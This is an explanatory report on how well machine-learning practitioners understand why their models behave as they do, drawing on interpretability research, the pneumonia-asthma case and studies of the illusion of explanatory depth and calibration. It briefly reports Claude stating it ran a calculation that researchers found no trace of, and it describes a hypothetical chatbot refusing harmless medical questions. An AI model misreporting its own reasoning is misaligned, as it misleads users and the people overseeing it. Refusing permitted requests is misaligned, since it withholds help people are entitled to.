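# How well machine-learning practitioners understand why their models behave as they do

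## What it means to understand a trained model

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a programmer writes a procedure for working out the rules that turn an input into an output from examples, instead of writing those rules directly. A computer runs the procedure, and the result is a model, which consists of a long list of numbers and a short program that combines them with an input to produce a risk score, a label for a photograph or a paragraph of text. In this report, a practitioner is anyone who builds, trains, fine-tunes, evaluates or approves such models as part of their work. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset.

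Practitioners often have to explain a model's behavior to others, such as a colleague who wants to fix a fault, a doctor who wants to know why a patient scored low, or a committee that wants to know whether the model is safe to release. Some of these explanations sound right but are wrong, and the person giving them may not be able to tell. Finding out how often that happens requires a definition of "understanding why", because people use the phrase for at least four different things.

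### Why reading the code is not enough

Most current models are neural networks: long chains of multiplications and additions with a simple nonlinear step after each layer. Write the network as $f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ is the list of numbers, which practitioners call parameters or weights. The programmer chooses the shape of $f$ and a loss function $L$, which measures how far the outputs lie from the right answers on the training examples. The weights usually start out random. Training then repeats one step a great many times:

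$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

For each weight, the computer calculates which direction of change would lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in that direction ($\eta$ sets how far). The code for this loop specifies how to update the weights but contains no rules about cats, asthma or grammar. The training examples largely determine the weights' final values.

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every weight and still be unable to say how the network tells a cat from a dog. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* trains and runs a small GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, in a single file of 200 lines of plain Python. Julio's *Demystifying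 AI* counts 4,192 parameters in this model, compared with hundreds of billions in ChatGPT. Someone who has read all 200 lines knows the whole algorithm but still can't say why ChatGPT gave a particular answer, because that depends on weights that are not in the file.

The companies that make the largest models admit that they do not fully understand them. OpenAI writes in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." Anthropic writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies a model learns arrive "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

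A network's weights normally come from training, but there has been a small exception since the autumn of 2026. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-6 Astra wrote the weights of networks that play the arcade game Breakout, without training them or using tools. One such network, from the earlier MIT experiment that the paper replicates, used only 815 of its 20,486 weights. Two language models, working separately, translated Astra's network back into ordinary Python, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. So a neural network need not be a black box, but the method works where somebody could have written a program anyway. Nobody has a program for what a handwritten 9 looks like, and on handwritten digits Astra's weights averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 97%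 for ordinary training.

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, found a similar divide when they gave Astra small networks to build, repair and analyze. It passed all 448 test cases in which the weights alone fixed the answer, and 241 of its 243 failures came on networks with learned weights. (Most of those failures also turned on real data that Astra never saw, so unreadable weights are not the whole story.)

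### Four claims and their tests

In the weakest sense, a person understands why a model behaves as it does if they can predict its outputs on new inputs. The test is to show them such inputs, record their guesses, then run the model and count how many guesses were right. Simulatability is how well an observer can do this, with or without the help of an explanation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) uses the word more strictly, for a model whose every calculation a person could step through in reasonable time. Even a decision tree fails that standard if it is large enough.

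The speaker may instead mean that they know which parts of the input caused the output. Feature attribution methods give this type of explanation by assigning each input feature a share of the credit for a prediction. A counterfactual test checks the explanation by changing one part of the input and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation implies. If the word "urgent" made the filter flag an email, the same email without that word should get through.

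A claim about mechanism goes further and describes what happens inside the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) defines a mechanism, following the philosophy of science, as a set of parts and activities organized so as to produce the phenomenon. To test such a claim, a researcher disables or alters a part and checks whether the output changes as predicted. An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the output, not if it merely sounds plausible. In one case, Anthropic's model Claude claimed to have run a calculation, but Josh Batson, a researcher at the company, said his team's tools showed "no evidence at all" that it had (Fortune, 2025).

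Mechanism is also the least understood aspect of a trained model. OpenAI researchers have trained language models with most weights held at zero, so that the few remaining connections form circuits a person can understand. However, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that keeping such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters "remains a challenge".

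Finally, the speaker may mean that they know what in the training produced the behavior, such as a group of examples, a labeling habit, or a choice of loss. This claim can also be tested counterfactually, this time at the training stage, by removing the suspected examples, retraining, and checking whether the behavior goes away. Retraining is prohibitively expensive for a very large model, but a fine-tuning run may take only an afternoon.

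Other writers divide the field differently. *Hyper-Representations* (2024), for example, lists three routes to insight into a network: its behavior, the factors that generated it, and its weights. This section separates input causes from prediction because people can easily have one without the other. Lipton imagines an image classifier whose training photographs contain no orange objects except basketballs, so it learns to call anything orange a basketball. An engineer who believes the model recognizes basketballs will predict its output correctly on every photograph from that collection but be wrong about the cause. A photograph of another orange object, such as a pumpkin, would reveal the mistake.

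Predicting a model's outputs perfectly doesn't reveal how it computes them either. The philosopher Emily Sullivan gives the example of factorials, which a computer can calculate by two different procedures. Both return 5,040 for 7, and anyone who knows what a factorial is can always predict the output without knowing which procedure is running. Knowing which inputs cause the output also doesn't reveal the mechanism, since a person can change a field and see the score change without looking at the model's weights.

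Engineers can know which training data caused a behavior without knowing the mechanism that produces it. An engineer who fine-tunes a chatbot on a thousand curt replies, and then gets curt replies, has good reason to think the data caused them. Retraining without that data would settle whether it did, but would not show which weights produce the curtness. Intuitions about causes can also be wrong. The Breakout network follows the ball, and its translations into Python contained no connection to the bricks, although anyone watching it clear the screen would assume that it takes account of where they are.

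### The model that scored asthma as good news

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case in this field. A project in the mid-1990s compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a network had an AUC (the chance that a model rates a random patient who died as higher-risk than a random patient who lived) of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. But another system in the project, which learned readable rules, produced the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia.

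In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A hospital that used the model's score to decide whom to send home would have taken that care away from people who needed it. The team rejected the neural networks and used logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but let them correct it by changing one number.

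Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and 46 features for each. They fitted a type of model that is nearly as flexible as a neural network but that a person can read. It adds up separate contributions:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death, each of the 46 $f_j$ is a curve for a single feature, and each of the 10 $f_{ij}$ covers a pair of features. A patient with a total of about −2.2 has the average risk of roughly 10%. Adding a term of −0.5 would lower that patient's risk to about 6%. The asthma term was negative, as before.

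A person with the additive model's 56 graphs and a calculator can predict the score it will give any patient. The effect of each input is also clear. For example, switching asthma from yes to no changes the total by the height of the asthma graph, plus any pair term that includes asthma. The model's mechanism is the sum itself, with no hidden steps.

The neural networks were much less well understood. Their AUC measured how well they predicted deaths, not how well people could predict the networks' outputs. Caruana and colleagues inferred that the networks had learned the asthma pattern, writing that if the rule system had learned it, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too"; in a talk, Caruana (2017) said they "probably did, too". A counterfactual test would flip the asthma field in some patients' records and run the network again, but the 2015 account reports no such test. The inference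 is still a good one because three other kinds of model learned the same pattern.

The remaining question is what in the training caused the model's behavior. The intensive-care explanation is convincing, but it rests on medical knowledge rather than an experiment with the model. Lipton qualifies it with "presumably" when retelling the case. Caruana's talk adds a second cause, that asthmatics go to a doctor sooner, and nobody seems to have separated the two effects. Retraining the model on asthmatics who received ordinary care would separate them, but deliberately collecting that data would mean withholding treatment.

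The additive model also gave lower risk scores to patients with chronic lung disease and to patients with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues could read each condition's exact effect on the score off the graph, but they could only guess why the model had learned it. They wrote that they "suspect" the cause was early and aggressive care, as with asthma, and called for further investigation. They also warned of such models that "it is tempting to interpret them causally", though retraining with a correlated feature added or removed would change the curves.

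Whether the model is wrong depends on what it is used for. Caruana (2022) notes that the unrepaired model is good for a health insurer, which wants to know how patients fare under the care they actually get.

### Felt and tested understanding

Felt understanding is a person's own sense, or rating, of how well they understand something. Tested understanding is what they can demonstrate through correct predictions, explanations that hold up when checked, and repairs that work. Overestimation is the amount by which felt understanding exceeds tested understanding. The question is whether practitioners overestimate their understanding, by how much, and for which of the four claims.

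People who admit that they do not understand a model are not overestimating their understanding. By this measure the pneumonia team did well. They knew how to remove the asthma problem from a neural network, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need fixing. The original project had not recognized the lung disease and chest pain patterns, which suggests that the worry was sound. A reviewer who deleted the asthma rule and declared the model understood would have been overconfident. Lillicrap and Kording also avoid overestimating their understanding when they write that nobody they know feels they grasp how trained networks work.

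A gap between self-rated and actual understanding is meaningful only if both concern the same claim. Someone who rates their understanding highly because they can predict a model's behavior is right to do so if they can in fact predict it. The rating becomes misleading if they, or the people relying on them, take it as evidence that the person knows the model's mechanism.

### Whether understanding requires a mechanism

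Some philosophers doubt that the mechanism matters so much. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that scientists can use an opaque model to understand the world, and that what holds them back is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting what the model picks up to what is going on outside it. She compares three neural networks that are equally opaque:

- One sorts photographs of moles into cancerous and healthy. Doctors already have extensive evidence tying a mole's appearance to melanoma, so the model can add to what they understand.
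- Another, called Deep Patient, predicts disease from medical records. It did oddly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because routine checkups screen everyone for it, which suggests that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.
- The last guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs, with a score of 91% for men when it has five pictures of each. It relies partly on grooming and on how people pose, so it cannot support the biological theory its makers wanted to test.

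Since the opacity is the same in all three and the understanding is not, Sullivan concludes that opacity is not the main obstacle.

The comparison shows that the link matters, but not that the mechanism is irrelevant, and the two are hard to separate. Anyone who discovers that Deep Patient tracks screening habits has learned something about which features the model uses. The asthma case supports this objection. The fault lay in the link between a low score and a patient's real danger, and people found it by reading a model. The debate continues. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, a term philosophers use for models that describe a regularity without capturing its cause.

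Williams and colleagues argue for mechanistic understanding because it gives control, since someone who knows which parts are responsible for a behavior knows where to intervene. They do not think there is one correct way to divide a network into parts, and would judge a division by how well it supports prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. Lillicrap and Kording think it is currently more useful to know the architecture, the loss and the learning rule, because an engineer who knows these can build the next system. An engineer who has only the finished weights can do little beyond the task the weights already perform.

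The dispute is narrower for practitioners because Sullivan is writing about understanding the world *with* a model. She grants that a black box can prevent people from understanding the model itself, which is what practitioners have to explain. She goes further in the later *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, arguing that higher stakes call for more transparency as well as stronger outside validation. Whichever philosopher is right, a practitioner who claims only to be able to predict a model can settle that claim with a prediction test. Someone who claims to know the mechanism has to intervene on the model's parts, because it is possible to predict a model well and still be wrong about what is inside.

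## The illusion of explanatory depth, and whether expertise cures it

Psychologists have studied the gap between how well people think they understand something and how well they understand it when tested, mostly using everyday devices such as zippers and can openers. *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), the best-known work, by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University, introduced the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's tendency to rate their understanding of how something works higher before trying to explain it than after. The participants were lay people, so the results suggest looking for the illusion in machine-learning practitioners but do not show whether they have it.

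### The original experiment

Participants first learned to rate their understanding on a scale from 1 (shallow) to 7 (deep). Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, describes the training example, a crossbow, with pictures showing what explanations rated 1, 4 and 7 would look like. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants then rated their understanding of 48 items, wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, and rated those four again. Next they answered a diagnostic question that required a grasp of the mechanism, read an expert's account of it, and gave a final rating.

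People rated their understanding lower once they had written their explanations. In a more recent experiment, reported in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked 240 people in the United States and Canada, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to rate their understanding of six devices and explain one. The average rating for the explained device fell from 3.99 to 3.60, about a fifth of a standard deviation. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) also found the illusion for devices, in three studies with 607 participants in total. The effect is easy to reproduce but not very large.

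Both ratings measure how well people feel they understand something. A fall from 4.0 to 3.6 shows that people changed their minds, but not which rating was closer to the truth. The diagnostic question and the expert account can help determine that, but the three-phase version that Meyers and colleagues describe as standard includes neither.

### Why mechanisms fool people more than facts

Rozenblit and Keil ran the same kind of test on other kinds of knowledge. People's ratings of their own knowledge changed little or not at all after they had to state facts such as national capitals, retell the plot of a film, or describe a procedure such as cooking pasta. If people overrated themselves at everything, those ratings should have fallen too.

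Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, list four causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed for the illusion. One is that it is harder to tell when an explanation is complete than when a fact is. People who try to name the capital of Peru know within seconds whether they can, but an explanation of a zipper could stop at "the slider pushes the teeth together" or go on to the shape of each tooth. Another is that people get less practice at explaining complex things than at recalling facts, so they have fewer chances to discover that they can't explain something.

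The other two causes are that people overestimate how well they will remember something they have looked at, and that people who can name a system's top-level parts tend to assume they know the levels underneath. The last cause probably matters most for neural networks. An engineer can say that a language model's attention layers move information between words and that the loss rewards the right next word. Both statements are true of a model that answers politely and of one that insults the user, so they can't explain the difference.

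*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes another confusion, between knowing how to operate a device and knowing how its parts produce its behavior. Someone pairing a phone with a speaker may ask "How does this work?" when they want to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. Similarly, when researchers ask people how well they understand a device, people may answer whether they can use it. As the title indicates, people rate their understanding lower when the wording points to the mechanism. Practitioners asked how well they understand a model may likewise answer whether they can predict its outputs.

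Being able to predict something may even strengthen the illusion. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026), an essay on working scientists, argues that a model that predicts well gives its makers the feeling of having found a cause, whether or not they have. Its oldest example is Isaac Newton, who was asked in the 1690s which of three dice outcomes was most probable. Newton calculated the right answer but, like the engineer with Lipton's basketball classifier, had the wrong reason for it. His verbal explanation would have produced wrong answers for slight variants of the problem. The essay reports no new experiment on scientists, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

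Social pressure may also lead people to overrate their understanding. Meyers and colleagues cite work in which people overrated their grasp of inflation more than their grasp of the stock market, apparently because inflation seemed more desirable to know about. If that is right, the workplace is a bad setting for honest self-ratings, because it is highly desirable for engineers to know why their own models misbehave.

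### Whether expertise helps

Engineers know much more about models than lay people know about zippers, but this may not protect them from the illusion. In three experiments, *The Curse of Expertise* (Fisher and Keil, 2016) tested more generally whether knowing more about a field makes people better judges of how well they can explain topics in it. Expertise made people more confident that they could explain a wide variety of things. The confidence was not justified, and people were surprised by the limits of their understanding once they had written full explanations.

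In the first experiment, education improved self-assessment, and people with more education accurately judged their own ability on topics they knew only through familiarity, which Fisher and Keil call passive expertise. In the second experiment, educated people overrated their understanding of topics related to their college major. The third experiment traced this error to people's failure to recognize how much detail they had forgotten. They seem to have judged themselves by what they knew at their peak.

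How far this applies to practitioners depends on what they are explaining. An engineer who fine-tuned a model last spring knew at the time which examples the team had filtered out, which of several runs it had kept, and why. The engineer will have forgotten much of that detail, and Fisher and Keil's result suggests that they will not notice. This is a concern for claims that something in the training caused a behavior, but less so for claims about mechanism, because nobody ever knew the mechanism of most large models and so could not have forgotten it. A college major is also a weak stand-in for a job, because someone who works with a training pipeline every day keeps refreshing the details and may forget much less than a graduate does.

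Other evidence suggests that experts overestimate their knowledge less than non-experts do. *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* combines 17 studies of whether people claim to know terms that do not exist. The more people knew about a topic, the less often they claimed to know its made-up terms, and comparisons of experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology gave similar results. The John Templeton Foundation describes experiments by Yuhan Han and David Dunning in which people answered quiz questions and rated their confidence. Experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment were on average less overconfident than non-experts.

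These results are compatible with Fisher and Keil's because the tasks differ. Spotting an invented term requires only recognition, and a quiz question has a definite answer. Both tasks are closer to the knowledge of facts and procedures, which Rozenblit and Keil found to be less prone to the illusion. An expert can be very good at recognizing that a method is new to them and still overrate how well they could explain one they use every week.

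People with a little expertise may overestimate their understanding more than either novices or experts do. *Learning More Than You Can Know* finds that introductory education can make learners overestimate what they know about material they never studied. Such education gives them a rough framework into which plausible but wrong interpretations fit easily. A practitioner who has taken one short course on interpretability tools, or a manager who has attended a few briefings on how language models work, is in roughly the same position as these learners.

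The person who approves a model usually has more authority than the people who built it, so it matters whether power makes the illusion worse. Körner and colleagues tested this by giving participants a sense of power or measuring how powerful they felt. Power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on the illusion of explanatory depth. These results give no reason to think that senior reviewers are much more prone to the illusion than anyone else, although the participants were not reviewers.

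Experts can also cope with partial understanding by not relying on it. Shiffrin and colleagues mention scientists who build mathematical models for designing airplane wings but admit they can't fully explain why the models work. Manufacturers test the design in a wind tunnel before they build it, rather than trusting the equations alone.

### Knowledge that belongs to someone else

Another explanation of the illusion is the community-of-knowledge account, which the psychologists Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb put forward in 2016. It starts from the fact that people rarely need to know things individually, and holds that they mistake other people's knowledge for their own. As Wilson points out, almost everyone knows that humans need oxygen, but few could say why, and those who can't still count themselves as knowing it. Rabb, Philip Fernbach and Sloman extended the account in 2019 by linking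 the illusion to having access to knowledge, for instance through a phone with an internet connection.

Sloman and Rabb tested the idea with made-up phenomena, so that no participant could already know about them. Some people read that scientists understood the phenomenon and others that scientists did not, but neither group learned how it worked. Brown University (2016) reports that people felt they understood a phenomenon better when scientists supposedly did, whether the text presented it as simple or complex. In the fourth experiment, with 257 volunteers, the researchers shortened the description and reminded readers that a description is not an explanation. Participants still rated their own understanding higher on average when scientists supposedly understood the phenomenon (2.10 against 1.90).

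A difference of 0.2 is small, but the effect has been replicated. *You Understand, So I Understand* repeated the test with nearly 300 people and found average ratings of 3.11 when scientists understood the material and 2.70 when they did not. People also rated their own ability to *explain* the material higher when scientists understood it (3.09 against 2.72), even though nobody had explained it to them.

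Companies that build large models divide the work among teams, which can make a model's behavior seem better understood than it is. Suppose one team assembles the data, another runs the training, and a third evaluates the finished chatbot, which refuses harmless questions about medicine. The evaluators know how often it refuses, the data team knows that it removed a set of medical forum posts, and the training team knows that it raised the penalty for unsafe answers. Each team may feel that the refusals are well understood because it assumes the other teams understand the rest. Yet nobody has checked whether the missing posts or the higher penalty caused the refusals. Shiffrin and colleagues call the most extreme case the illusion of explanatory completeness, in which people admit that they don't fully understand something but believe that the best experts do, although for a neural network's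 mechanism there may be no such expert.

Shared understanding can still be real understanding. No single person knows how to build an airliner, but people build them together. Sloman does not regard sharing as a defect. In The Brown Daily Herald's *Study reveals people's inflated senses of their own knowledge* (2017), he says that "the mind is a shared entity", and Rabb calls sharing a weakness only if people overestimate their own knowledge. Rabb also warns there of an "echo chamber" in which nobody has a thorough understanding.

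The reply is right if the knowledge exists and people can get at it. If the data team wrote down what it removed and why, and the training team logged each change of penalty, an engineer can combine the two records, retrain without each change in turn, and find out what caused the refusals. The company then did understand the behavior, or could within a few days. If only someone who has since left remembers the reasons, people at the company may feel they understand the behavior just as well, but they don't. It is easy to tell the two cases apart by asking for the explanation and seeing whether anyone can produce it. Written records help much more with the causes of a behavior in training than with its mechanism, because people can only write down what somebody has found out.

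### What a falling rating measures

The standard interpretation is that people who try to explain a zipper notice gaps in their knowledge of zippers and lower their rating of how well they understand them. Meyers and colleagues tested this by having participants rate their understanding of six things, explain one, and then rate all six again. If the standard interpretation is correct, the rating for the explained item should fall and the others should stay roughly the same.

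The other ratings fell too. In the second and third experiments, Meyers and colleagues added a group that typed out a dull description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. In the third, they also replaced most of the devices with unrelated topics: how snow forms, how earthquakes occur, how trade with China affects the average American and how legal immigration affects the job market. The table gives the average drop on the seven-point scale.

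| What people rated a second time | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item they had explained | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| The five items they had not explained | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| All six items, after copying text | no such group | 0.19 | 0.15 |

In the second experiment, about half of the drop for the explained item also appeared in people who had explained nothing, so part of the effect comes from answering the same question twice. In the third experiment, the explained item fell by only 0.06 points more than items did among people who had copied text. Meyers and colleagues found no sign that explaining an item had a special effect on that item, but they warn against concluding that explaining something else works better, because the pattern varied from item to item.

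The researchers acknowledge a flaw in the comparison with the copying group. More people dropped out of the explaining group, leaving 119 in that group and 145 in the copying group in the third experiment, and those who stayed may have been more reflective. The researchers answer that the third experiment lost more people than the second but found smaller effects, and one would expect the opposite if dropouts were producing the result.

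Wilson found a similar spread with a different design. Participants explained six of twelve devices, and ratings for the other six fell even further than ratings for those they had explained, although Wilson had predicted a smaller fall. The quality of the explanations did not affect how far the effect spread, which counts somewhat against the idea that people are responding to particular gaps. In a second experiment, the illusion was still partly present a week later, both for devices people had already explained and for new ones, so one session of explaining does not cure it permanently.

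Wilson also suggests that the drop could be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme the second time. This seems unlikely to be the main cause. Regression pulls high ratings down and low ratings up, so in an unselected group the average should stay roughly the same. Regression also would not make the average fall further after explaining than after copying.

The illusion is still real despite these results. Someone who fails to explain a zipper learns that they overrate their understanding, and can sensibly lower their rating for snow too. Ratings for facts and procedures barely drop, which is also evidence against the idea that *any* second rating would be lower. But the results undermine the use of the drop as a measure of the illusion. If a rating falls by half a point after an explanation, the person may have found a gap in their knowledge of that particular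 thing, or a hard writing task may have made them less confident about everything. In the second case, people whose first rating was accurate would also lower it, and would end up underrating themselves.

An engineer who tries this exercise at work may sound less confident after explaining a model to colleagues. That doesn't necessarily mean they have found a problem, and they may now doubt things they actually know. Only testing the explanation can show whether the doubt is justified.

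### Lay people with feature attributions

Chromik and colleagues did include a test, using a machine-learning model instead of the zippers of the earlier experiment. They ran it on 40 people recruited through a university mailing list, with a moderator present by video, and on 107 online workers without one. They describe the participants as educated lay users, though 33 of the 147 agreed or rather agreed that they had some practical knowledge of AI. Because the study was about non-technical users, it provides little evidence about people who build models.

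Participants acted as private lenders deciding whom to lend to. A random forest, a model that takes a vote among many decision trees (100 in this case), predicted each applicant's risk of default from seven facts about them. A spreadsheet showed 16 applications at a time. The color of each cell showed how far that fact had pushed the prediction above or below the average risk of 32%. SHAP, a popular feature attribution method, calculated these contributions. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one applicant's predicted risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could load new applications or invent one and see its predicted risk.

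The online group first spent time with the predictions alone and rated their understanding. Both groups then explored the colored spreadsheet, wrote an explanation of how the model worked, answered eight test questions, and finally saw how they had done. They rated themselves after every stage, with these averages out of 7:

| Rating given after | With moderator (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
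|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the attributions | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The attributions made the online group feel that they understood the model better. Writing an explanation clearly lowered ratings of understanding in the moderated group but not in the online group, whose members spent less time on it. Taking the test made no significant difference to either group. Seeing their results lowered the online group's ratings, and their final average was below the one from before they saw any attributions.

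Their tested understanding was poor. Six questions asked for a predicted risk in one of five ranges, and two asked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk, so a person guessing at random would expect

$$6 \times \tfrac{1}{5} + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.87$$

correct answers. The moderated group averaged 2.85 out of eight and the online group 2.66. People had learned something, but not much.

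The study cannot show how the tool affected scores, because everyone saw the attributions before the test. A second limit is that the rating scale covered what causes the model's outputs, namely the importance of features and how they interact, while the test required people to predict those outputs. The final drop in ratings also differs from the classic illusion. Rozenblit and Keil's participants lowered their ratings after trying to explain, but most of the online workers did so only after seeing a bad score. This is discouraging for teams that hope writing an explanation will be enough to expose a weak one.

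### How to test engineers

None of these experiments used the procedure to test engineers on models they had built, so we can't infer the size of the illusion among practitioners from their results. Chromik and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, to their knowledge, nobody had systematically studied the illusion in people using AI explanations of any kind. Researchers have studied practitioners, including in experiments with data scientists using interpretability tools, but they were investigating other questions.

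A suitable experiment would differ from the zipper version in several ways. Most basically, it would have no expert account to compare answers with, since no expert knows how most trained networks work. The researchers would have to get the right answers from the model itself, which suggests using small fine-tuned models that they could retrain many times.

The ratings also need a different form. A self-rating of 4.6 out of 7 and a test score of 2.7 out of 8 are in different units, so the difference between them means nothing. It would be better to ask engineers to forecast their own score. For each engineer $i$ and each type of claim $k$, overestimation is then

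$$O_{ik} = \hat{s}_{ik} - s_{ik}$$

where $\hat{s}_{ik}$ is the number of questions the engineer expects to get right and $s_{ik}$ is the number they do get right. A negative value means that the engineer was too modest. (Asking for a level of confidence on every single answer would add detail, and there are standard ways of scoring that.)

The experiment could run as follows:

1. Each engineer names two models they fine-tuned, one within the past month and one at least six months ago, and forecasts their score on all four types of claim for both.
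2. A random half of the engineers write a causal explanation of one chosen behavior in one of the models. The other half copy out a text of the same length. Within each half, some may consult their team's records throughout, including during the test, and some may not.
3. Everyone forecasts their scores again, for both models.
4. Everyone takes the test. They predict outputs on new inputs and say how the output will change when one part of an input changes. They name a part of the network that produces the behavior, and a set of training examples that caused it.
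5. The researchers check the answers by running the model on the new and altered inputs, disabling the named part, and retraining without the named examples. As a comparison, they also disable a random part of the same size and remove the same number of random examples.
6. Engineers see their results and make a last forecast for a fresh set of questions.

The engineers who copy text must be different people from those who explain a model, because Meyers and colleagues' results suggest that explaining one model would lower an engineer's forecasts for both. The older model tests Fisher and Keil's suggestion that forgotten detail is the problem. If it is, engineers should overestimate themselves more on that model, mostly on what in the training caused the behavior. Letting engineers consult the records tests the reply about shared knowledge. If those who can look things up score as well as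 they forecast, their confidence was reasonable, even if they could not have answered from memory.

Recruiting enough people would be hard. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between the explaining and copying groups, using a one-tailed test at the usual 5% level, the study would need a little over 100 engineers in each group. It would need only about 54 in total to detect an average overestimation of the same relative size, because each person's forecast is compared with their own score. Overestimation should therefore be the main result, and the drop after explaining a secondary one.

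If engineers' forecasts fall after they write an explanation and land close to their real scores, writing explanations is an easy and useful habit. If the forecasts fall below the real scores, the exercise makes competent people doubt themselves. If engineers behave like Chromik and colleagues' online workers, whose forecasts hardly moved until they saw their results, a team would have to run the tests, because asking people to explain themselves would not reveal gaps in their understanding.

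## When an expert's confidence can be trusted

Researchers can check a stated probability against results, if they have enough of them, which they can't do with a self-rating out of 7. Suppose a practitioner attaches a probability to every claim about a model, such as an 80% chance that the chatbot will refuse a certain request, and a colleague then tests the claims. The record of predictions and results shows how reliable that person's confidence is. Psychologists have studied such records for weather forecasters, doctors and political experts. Confidence was a good guide to accuracy in some kinds of work and a poor one in others, and the differences suggest when to trust a practitioner's confidence.

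### Calibration, accuracy and resolution

According to *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), people are calibrated if, over the long run, the share of their statements that prove true equals the probability they gave. An engineer who calls many statements 80% likely is overconfident if only 70% of them are true, and underconfident if 95% are. A single wrong statement is little evidence of poor calibration, because someone who says 70% expects to be wrong three times in ten.

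Accuracy is how often a person is right. An engineer who gets 55% of predictions about a model right and claims 55% confidence is perfectly calibrated but not much help. Another who gets 90% right and claims 99% confidence is overconfident but knows far more about the model.

An expert also needs to tell likely claims from unlikely ones, which researchers call resolution. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Resolution matters to anyone reviewing a model because it shows which claims most need checking.

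### Scoring a reviewer's confidence

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is a common way to score probabilities. For $N$ claims it is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability that claim $i$ is true, and $o_i$ is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. A perfect score is 0, and a person who says 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Suppose a reviewer states 95% confidence in each of 20 claims about a model and is right on 15. The score is

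$$\frac{15 \times 0.05^2 + 5 \times 0.95^2}{20} = 0.2275$$

If the reviewer had said 75% each time, the score would have been 0.1875 instead of 0.2275. The five mistakes account for nearly all of the actual score, because the Brier score penalizes confident errors heavily. With one more mistake, the reviewer would have scored 0.2725, which is worse than the score of someone who knew nothing about the model and said 50% every time.

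The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into parts. Sort the claims into groups by stated probability, so that group $t$ has $n_t$ claims, a stated probability $r_t$ and a share $c_t$ that proved true. If $\bar{c}$ is the share true overall, then

$$B = \bar{c}(1-\bar{c}) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_t n_t(r_t - c_t)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_t n_t(c_t - \bar{c})^2$$

The first term depends only on how often the reviewer was right, and equals 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The second is the penalty for miscalibration, which is (0.95 − 0.75)² = 0.04. The last is resolution, which is zero because the reviewer gave every claim the same probability.

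A colleague might also get 15 of the 20 right, but say 90% on ten claims (nine of them true) and 60% on the other ten (six true). The colleague has no calibration error and a resolution of 0.0225, which gives a score of 0.165. Both people got the same number right, but the colleague has also shown the team where most of the mistakes are likely to be.

Twenty claims are too few to detect small errors in calibration, but this error is large. A person who was right 95% of the time would get five or more of 20 independent claims wrong only about once in 400 sets. Claims about a single model, however, are often not independent. If all five failures came from one false belief about the training data, the reviewer made only one mistake.

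### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate three errors that researchers had often treated as one:

- Overestimation, as before, means thinking you did better than you did.
- Overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than other people.
- Overprecision is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate. When researchers ask for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the length of the Nile, and put many such questions, the ranges contain the true value less than half the time.

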